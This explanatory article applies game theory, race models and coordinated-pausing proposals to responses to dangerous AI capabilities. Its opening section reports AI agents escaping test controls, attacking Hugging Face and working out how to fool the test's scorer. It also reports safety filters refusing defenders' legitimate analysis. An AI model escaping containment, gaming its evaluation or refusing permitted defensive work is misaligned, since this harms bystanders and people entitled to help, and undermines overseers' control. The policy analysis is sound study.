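# Pre-commitment and cost-sharing for responses to dangerous AI capabilities

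## What a response to a dangerous capability involves

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. Examples include finding software flaws at scale and automating AI research. When one appears, somebody has to hold the system back, stop training its successor or repair whatever it can now break. These responses take money and time. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are usually the first to know, and they also have the most to lose by stopping. Pre-commitment and cost-sharing are ways to settle beforehand who will act and who will pay.

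### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that separated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, an online library where developers share AI models and datasets. No human told them to do this. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

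Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI system whose origin it did not know (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that the attacker was its own system until 20 July. One of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant.

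Both companies had to commit resources to the response. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack, wrote for the security training institute SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell leftover test code from real malware. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. Infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), though OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. Delay was probably the greater burden, since OpenAI suspended some training and kept its biggest planned run on hold. Three researchers from the outside evaluator METR also spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, according to noze's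 *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

This work protected many people beyond those who did it. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The maker of a software package that OpenAI uses learned of flaws in it, which helps the maker's other customers. OpenAI's competitors got a detailed warning for free, and one of the main ones, Anthropic, searched its own records and found three cases of its models doing something similar.

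### How a dangerous capability comes to light

An evaluation tests what a model can do, and developers run most evaluations before release. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Testers often switch off protections that customers would encounter, so that they can find the upper limit of a model's skill. The results can therefore differ greatly from how the product behaves. When OpenAI later reran the July test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

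An evaluation also finds mainly what its designers thought to look for. The July test, a set of 898 hacking problems named ExploitGym, scored whether a model could exploit a given piece of software, but not whether hundreds of agents would work together against a bystander. That emerged through an incident, the other way to discover a dangerous capability, in which harm or a near miss comes before the explanation. Because the evaluation itself caused the July incident, a developer that promises to act on test results also has to secure the tests.

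### The possible responses and who pays for them

A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as training, internal use or release, while other work goes on. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter, but makes sense now because researchers have something to study. On this argument, the value of a delay depends on the work people do during it.

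| Response | Who bears most of the cost | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The developer, which loses sales; customers, who wait | Anyone the model could harm; defenders, who gain time |
| Halted training | The developer, which may lose its lead | The public; other developers, if the findings spread |
| Limits on internal use | The developer's researchers, who work more slowly | The developer itself; outsiders within the model's reach |
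| Repair of what the capability threatens | Software makers and the operators of exposed systems | Everyone who relies on those systems |
| Emergency measures by a state | The developers under restriction and their customers; taxpayers | Residents of that state, and often people elsewhere |

Developers have more reason to adopt limits on internal use unprompted than any other response, because a model loose in their own network threatens them too. But these limits can slow research. When OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, it announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and it later locked away the research model that had led the attack.

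Repair is the part of a response that people who had no role in building the model most often pay for. Developers can choose to pay some of the cost. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised cyberdefence, beginning with operators of essential services in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). That is far more than anything OpenAI spent on investigating the incident, but OpenAI set the amount and chose the first recipients itself.

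States can act faster than they usually legislate. The Czech site natoaktual.cz, citing the Washington Post, reported that the Trump administration had temporarily restricted both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep US adversaries from misusing their technology. A standing power would need a law, and on 23 July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

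Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Delaying a release can similarly hurt defenders if it keeps a strong model from them while attackers find another one.

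Still, in most rows of the table a few actors bear the burden and many benefit, and each actor who could take on the burden is tempted to wait for someone else to do it. A developer may intend to pause but find good reasons not to when the time comes.

### Binding oneself in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His central claim, first published in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

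His example is the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces that he will pay only $16,000, the seller expects him to give way, because at $18,000 he would still be $2,000 better off than without the house. Suppose the buyer removes his own option of giving way by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would now leave him $3,000 worse off than walking away, so he will refuse, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept his offer.

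The bet works only if the seller knows about it and cannot pay the third party to cancel it. The penalty must also exceed what the buyer would gain by giving in. If it were only $1,000, he would still buy the house at $18,000 and lose the $1,000 as well.

A developer that says it will pause when its models reach a danger threshold is in the position of Schelling's buyer. Its rivals discount the statement because they know that continuing will be profitable then. They could believe it if the developer stood to lose more by continuing than by pausing. A rival that races only because it fears falling behind would then have less reason to race, but one that wants the lead for its own sake would take it. Schelling's buyer profits because his commitment changes what the seller does. If a commitment to pause changes nobody else's behaviour, it is worthwhile only if the safety work done during the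 pause justifies it.

Three words need separating here:

- A *plan* is what an actor intends to do, and the actor can revise it at will. After July OpenAI adopted a rule that staff who receive a severe alert about a model should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a plan.
- A *promise* gives somebody else a reason to expect the act. Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Breaking that promise would embarrass Anthropic, though it is hard to say how much embarrassment the company would accept if enough money were at stake.
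- A *pre-commitment* is a promise made before the event and backed by something that makes it costly to break, such as a deposit, a contract, a law or a reputation that the actor cannot afford to lose.

Turning a promise into a pre-commitment takes institutions. Schelling held that enforcing a promise requires at least an authority that can punish and a way of telling whether punishment is due. He pointed out that the "right" to be sued is valuable to a corporation because nobody would lend to a company that no court could hold to its word. Where no such authority exists, he suggested dividing the promise into small pieces. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, both will be tempted to cheat. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each payment is evidence that the next will be made. Developers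 could try the same approach with a series of short pauses, provided that each could see whether the other had stopped.

An actor can also use commitment to avoid a burden. Schelling borrowed the term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of spending a year's budget so early that a request for more becomes impossible to refuse. When an actor has visibly lost the power to help itself, others are left to pay. A developer or government could deliberately put itself in that position before the response to a dangerous capability has to be funded, so a cost-sharing agreement has to account for this tactic.

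### The actors and the time they have

At the end of 2026 the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American. Many of their staff doubt that any of them can slow down alone. In all, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

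Chinese developers such as Z.ai are some months behind, and they release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them privately. In July, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) put the common estimate of the gap between open models and the closed frontier at three to six months. Users can sometimes strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot take back downloaded copies. The US and Chinese governments each have authority over their own country's developers, but neither can order the other's to stop.

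That gap limits how long a response by the leaders alone can help. If an American developer finds a dangerous capability and holds the model back, defenders may have only a few months before something comparable is free to download. OpenAI expects outside models, including open ones, to "soon" reach the abilities that its agents showed in July. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's judgement, but his timeframe is of the same order as the estimates of the gap.

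A treaty or an industry agreement negotiated from scratch is unlikely to be ready in that time. The July attack ran for about four days, and OpenAI learned of its own part in it a week after the peak, so nobody could have negotiated anything while it was under way. Deciding who would pay afterwards was also slow. On 28 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for new security tools, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue did not want to sue, and his company of about 200 people lacked the means for a long case against a much larger one, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). In early August he said only that the talks were going well. OpenAI announced its own $1 billion programme in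 early September, about six weeks after it had admitted responsibility. That is quick for spending on such a scale, but it is about half of a three-month lead.

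## Why shared responses are underprovided

Most responses to a dangerous capability produce a public good, which is a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who contributed nothing, and that is not used up when one person enjoys it. For example, every developer could learn from the findings on the July attack without leaving less for the others. People who act separately tend to supply too little of such goods, for reasons that also apply to pauses and repairs.

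### How much restraint there should be

In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson set the standard for how much of a shared good to provide. Someone buying bread should stop when the next loaf is worth less to them than its price. But one more week of a pause benefits many people at once, so all their benefits count. Under Samuelson's condition, the pause has the right length when the benefits of one more week, added up over everyone who gains, equal the cost of that week.

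A developer that decides alone how long to pause weighs the whole cost against only its own benefit, so it ends the pause too early. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why large groups are the worst at providing shared goods. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, until no member gains enough to pay for the good alone. Bargaining over who should pay also gets harder. Olson thought that groups with one very large member could do better, because that member may gain enough to act without the others. The small members then free ride on the large one.

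Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous capability. Each can pause at a cost of 4, and every pause gives each of the five a benefit of 1.5. Each pause therefore produces a total benefit of 7.5, which exceeds its cost, so by Samuelson's condition all five should pause. But a developer gets only 1.5 of the benefit from its own pause, so pausing leaves it 2.5 worse off.

| Rivals that pause | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from continuing |
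|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 |

Each developer gets 2.5 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rivals do. So all five continue and get nothing, although they would get 3.5 each by pausing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The highest payoff in the table, 6, goes to a free rider that continues while the other four pause. In this game, developers will keep a promise to pause only if each would lose more than 2.5 by breaking it, or if somebody pays each of them more than 2.5 to keep it.

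Changing the numbers illustrates Olson's points. If 20 developers split the same benefit of 7.5, each would gain less than 0.4 from its own pause. If one of the five received 60% of the benefit, its share would be 4.5, and it would pause alone while the others carried on. A market leader with the most to lose from a public disaster might be in that position. OpenAI did suspend some training by itself after July, but a simpler explanation is that it had caused the attack.

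The example also leaves out benefits to the public. If each pause were worth a further 20 to people outside the five companies, Samuelson's sum would rise from 7.5 to 27.5, but the developers' own payoffs would stay the same. An agreement that satisfied all five could therefore still provide far too little restraint.

### When a pause works only if everyone joins

In a variant that changes one assumption, each developer receives the benefit of 7.5 only if all five pause, perhaps because any one model still running could do the damage. Each still gets 3.5 if all five pause. But a developer that continues while the other four pause now gets nothing, because its choice removes the benefit for itself as well as the others.

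A developer that pauses loses 4 for certain and gains 7.5 only if all four rivals also pause. Pausing is its best reply if the chance that they all do exceeds 4/7.5, or about 53%. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 85% likely to pause, since 0.855 to the fourth power is about 0.53. With nine rivals, each would have to be about 93% likely to pause. The required likelihood falls towards 53% if the rivals tend to move together, for instance because they are all reacting to the same incident.

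This game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to leave for a hare. It has two stable outcomes, in which everyone pauses or everyone races, depending on what they expect the others to do. Players who are confident enough that the others will pause will do so too, without the threat of a fine. Promises that take effect once enough rivals have signed work well here because they provide that confidence.

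Developers' public statements are consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described their position in July 2026 as the classic prisoner's dilemma, because any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. But pausing alone is a mistake in a stag hunt too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing is "in everyone's interest", which is also true in both games. The games differ in what a developer would do if it knew that all its rivals had stopped. It would keep going in a prisoner's dilemma but stop in a stag hunt.

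Some features of AI make the problem look like a prisoner's dilemma. Customers and investors go to whichever developer pulls ahead, so if four companies pause, the fifth has more reason to continue. Some harms, such as fraud, also grow gradually with the number of capable models in use, so a partial pause still helps, and each developer can leave the pausing to others. The stag hunt fits better where a single developer could expose everyone to a dangerous capability, as with an open-weight release that nobody can recall, and where the damage would ruin the developer that caused it.

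The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the risk of extinction can turn a race into a stag hunt. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before its rival faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise gets to shape the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush as well, because being first is safer and more rewarding. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

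Whether the prize is worth that depends on how bad it would be to live under the rival. If extinction counts as 0, one's own victory counts as 1, and the outcome without a rush falls halfway between the two countries' victories, then rushing against a patient rival is worth 0.5. Holding back is worth more if the rival's victory rates above about 0.11. On these numbers, only someone who thinks a rival's victory is almost as bad as extinction faces a prisoner's dilemma.

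Carlsmith also allows for actors that fit neither game. A developer or government that does not believe in the danger will race regardless of what others do, and would not want a general slowdown. Reassuring such an actor about its rivals' intentions is useless.

### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

In the first version of the example, the developers' contributions add up, while in the second the developer that does least decides the result. Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He illustrated a weakest-link good with a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. He also described "best-shot" goods, where only the best contribution matters, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile. Scott Barrett applied the same idea to international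 problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, and deflecting an asteroid would take one successful mission.

Hirshleifer concluded that free riding is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A landowner who skimps on their section of a shared flood wall gains little, because their own house floods too. When one good shot is enough, everyone except the best shooter can stop contributing, and even the best shooter considers only their own benefit. But the weakest-link result assumes that the members are much alike. A member that cares less about the good, or cannot afford it, sets the level for everyone. This is why richer countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poorer ones.

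What a partial pause achieves depends on the danger. If each additional model adds some risk, a pause is a total-effort good, and three developers that stop reduce the risk even if two others continue. If one system could cause the whole catastrophe, a pause is a weakest-link good, and its success depends on the least careful developer within reach of the capability, which may not be one of the leaders.

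Safety research is mostly a best-effort good at the discovery stage. Once one laboratory publishes a reliable way to catch a model that evades its monitors, the others can copy it, and five laboratories searching separately may just duplicate each other's work. But the discovery protects nobody until developers use it. If any single system could cause the danger, one laboratory that ignores the method leaves everyone at risk.

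Defensive repairs also require different kinds of effort at different stages. Writing a patch for widely used software is a best-effort task, because one good patch is enough and a single well-funded team can write it for the world. Installing the patch is a total-effort task, because each updated system means one fewer victim. Within a connected network, installation becomes a weakest-link task, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. One large donor can therefore get patches written and still leave most of the exposure in place.

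### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

Laboratory games show how people behave when a group has to reach a target together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students played in groups of six, and each began with €40. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, everyone had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing what they had left, depending on the version of the game.

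An equal share of the target was €20, which left €20 to take home. A student who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 on average at the 90% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and €36 at the 10% risk. So only the high-risk version gave students a clear selfish reason to meet the target. Even in that version, only about half the groups met it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the high-risk version. Groups generally failed at the lower risks. The failures at 90% are more worrying for AI, because those groups could have reached an outcome that was better for every member.

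In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew about a shared danger. Groups of ten students could contribute chips to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each of them €15. When they knew that 150 chips would be enough, most groups coordinated and avoided the catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

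The incentives explain the collapse. If a group knows that it needs 150 chips and has 149, the student who adds the last one pays at most €1, the price of the more expensive chips, and saves €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This saves the student who pays an expected 15 cents and the group an expected €1.50. A €1 chip is then worth buying for the group of ten but not for any one student, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

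*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing no threshold, though usually too little to avoid the catastrophe. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players also did better when they could tell each other how they felt about the game. Cooperative players kept investing after the group had fallen behind, but committed free riders did not change their behavior.

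Nobody knows the level of AI capability at which catastrophe becomes likely, so the version with an uncertain threshold is the closer match. Developers could agree on a substitute threshold, such as a particular test result, but it would help only if they believed that crossing it mattered. A developer that considered it arbitrary would again be weighing a certain cost against a small change in risk.

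Experiments with students playing for a few tens of euros provide little evidence of how often companies worth hundreds of billions would cooperate. The students acted for themselves, without shareholders or a government behind them, and the experimenter told them truthfully what failure would cost. They also gained nothing when another player fell behind, whereas developers compete for the same customers, so in this respect the experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it is. On the other hand, the heads of AI companies know each other, can talk for months and will deal with each other again, which can support restraint if each side can see what the other does. The experiments are better evidence of what increases cooperation than of how much cooperation to expect. Both the higher risk and the known threshold increased it for reasons that do not depend on the players being students.

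### Models of races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing to a rival.

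When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower can overtake a leader that applies safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to *s* − 0.2. The follower would rather lose as long as *s* × (1 − enmity) is at least *s* − 0.2, so the leader can apply safety of up to 0.2 divided by the enmity without being overtaken. If losing is as bad as disaster (enmity 1), the leader applies only 0.2 of safety and the risk of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader applies 0.4 and the risk is 60%. The leader therefore applies more safety when its lead is wider or the enmity is lower. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that it grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close has more reason to reduce its safety.

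*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition leads companies to invest less in safety than they would jointly choose, and names five conditions that make cooperation more likely. All five are quantities in the five-developer example (values in parentheses): more confidence that the others will pause, a larger gain if all pause (3.5), a smaller loss from pausing alone (2.5), a smaller reward for continuing while the rest pause (6), and a worse result if nobody pauses (0). Sharing the costs of a pause reduces the loss from pausing alone. Spreading the profits from AI more widely would reduce the reward for continuing while the rest pause, because the winner would keep less.

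Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far private and joint choices might differ. Three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research while AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the business of all three. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a laboratory to accept the delay. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint value, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, so it needs a reduction of 0.75%. Including the commercial prize it hopes to win by arriving first raises the required reduction to 8.3%.

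In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories finish the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Having more rivals also makes a laboratory less willing to slow down. It requires a 5.0% reduction in risk to accept a month's delay when there are two laboratories, and 10.6% when there are four.

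These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. If the assumed risk at full speed is 25%, a laboratory accepts a month's delay for a reduction of 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The common rule leaves just 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If it can delay arrival by at most a year, the risk in the main scenario falls only to 47%.

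Gan separates the effect of free riding from that of the contest between laboratories. Removing the prize for speed first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it when laboratories already count the full hazard of their own research closes only 39%, because the two forces multiply each other. A fund that compensates developers for the cost of pausing would ease the free-rider problem, but a developer that expects to lose its market would still want to know that its rivals had stopped.

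*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other over time. Each can change its speed of development at any moment, from a full pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate, but more slowly than capability does in a full race. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

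Three situations result, depending on the size of the risk:

- *Low risk.* The only stable course is to race. Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to want an agreement. The public might want one badly, but its losses do not enter the firms' profits.
- *Middling risk.* Racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In one worked example a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than by racing, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.
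- *High risk.* Pacing is stable, and permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The model also suggests that developers would resist pacing longest when they still think the risk is modest, which may be when a slowdown would be easiest to arrange.

These models disagree about whether information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that it does, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because each team in the older model chooses its level of safety only once, so news that a rival is close can only push it to take more risk. In the newer model, a firm can respond when a rival accelerates, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from accelerating. Real developers adjust all the time, which favours the newer result.

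The other disagreement is about the effect of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. In Gan's model, laboratories respond to safer technology by racing faster. When all three laboratories raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, their research share rises from 50% to 75% and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4%. A fund for safety research would therefore reduce risk in both models, but in Gan's, laboratories would offset part of the reduction by racing faster.

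### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Governments might be able to impose a common rule on their own companies, but many in Washington fear that this would give China the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds that a race to superintelligence would be against a state's own interest. It starts from the premises of those who want an American crash programme, who assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

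A rival that sees the United States approaching an AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces has reason to attack American data centres first. It might hold off if it could keep up through espionage, but then the race would not produce a lead. The system would also be ruinous if it escaped control. It would have to come from a very sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual advance, and that would leave the least time to work out how to control it. Whoever commanded the system inside the United States would also have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its enemies, which would undermine the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

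Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back, 2 to a state that races alone, 1 to each if both race and 0 to a state that holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, a far easier condition to meet than the 53% in the five-developer example. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on how much better mutual restraint is than winning. Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state could still choose to race. If it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one otherwise, and it considers defeat by China as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

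The argument is strongest against people who hold both premises. Someone who expects AI to strengthen a country slowly, through its economy, need not fear a sudden defeat and has less reason to think competition would lead to war. Katzke and Futerman accept that general technological rivalry would continue and propose limits only on projects to build superintelligence.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how harmful a catastrophe must be for states to choose restraint. In the paper's model, two states each pause or race, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from catastrophe is measured relative to the value of a safe victory. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, racing is the only stable outcome under the paper's formulas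 when the harm is below about 1.6 times the value of victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to race if it is unsure that racing can win.

If the states are unevenly matched, the leader can also choose to pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees this as its only chance. A Chinese developer some months behind could respond to an American pause in the same way. But the states in the model choose only once, so the leader cannot resume if it sees the follower catching up.

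Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of the cost are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government values avoiding a catastrophe 1.6 times as much as a victory over its main rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he values victory highly. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

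## How detection triggers a response

A promise to pause needs a trigger, meaning the test result, event or decision that brings the promised response into force. If the trigger is vague, each developer can later decide that its own model falls outside it. The experiments with a known threshold suggest that a trigger nobody doubts also helps the participants coordinate.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment explains the usual form of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are. The commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, the required safeguards, and a consequence if they are missing.

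Karnofsky's worked example concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He assumes this person went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. One safeguard must ensure that users who try hard to get such advice reliably fail. Another must make terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards may not release the model or even store it, so in practice it would have to pause development as the model approached the threshold.

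Testing for a dangerous capability is the hard part of triggering a response. The most direct experiment would give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat channel to learn where advice matters most. Most testers use much cheaper methods, such as question sets about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than advising someone who is making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards required once the tests suggest that the capability is near.

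People who disagree about when a dangerous AI capability will arrive can still sign the same if-then commitment. Those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than the tests, while those who expect it next year are assured of safeguards if they are right. The terms are best settled early, because the sceptics will want to renegotiate once they can see how much they will have to pay.

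Detection can trigger a response milder than a full pause. IFP, another Washington think tank, proposed in August 2026 setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A developer that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into serving customers and building applications, or into making the research safer. It would keep earning money, so complying would cost it less than a pause would.

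OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all put versions of the idea into their safety frameworks by 2024. Karnofsky doubts that companies will keep voluntary commitments when they face large commercial opportunities, and suggests an escape clause that frees a developer if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. The clause protects careful developers, but in the five-developer example, if the least careful company carried on, it could release the other four from their commitments.

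### Coordinated pausing

A commitment of this kind covers only the developer's own model, and its rivals may be weeks away from the same capability. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme in which one developer's failed test stops the others too. It has five steps:

1. *Evaluation.* Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The bar should be high, because a pause is so intrusive.
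2. *The developer's own pause.* When a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back its release. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and stops publishing related research. Nobody can restrict a model whose weights are public, so participants may not release frontier models openly.
3. *Notice and a shared pause.* The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who pause the same kinds of work on similar models.
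4. *Analysis.* The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. An auditor may help.
5. *Resumption.* Work restarts once the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it above the danger threshold, with harder and more varied tests, so a small improvement would not be enough to restart.

The scheme does not define "similar", which could refer to a model's design, size, training data or computing power. A broad definition would stop most of what every participant is building, while a narrow one would let rivals keep training near-copies of the model that failed. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this is a weaker commitment than pausing because of a competitor's model.

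They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the pause:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | The public and whistleblowers, informally | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
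| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing needs no contract or law and could start at once. But public pressure fades, and it is least likely to work when the model is very profitable. The public also cannot react to a model that a developer supplies privately to one client. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to this one.

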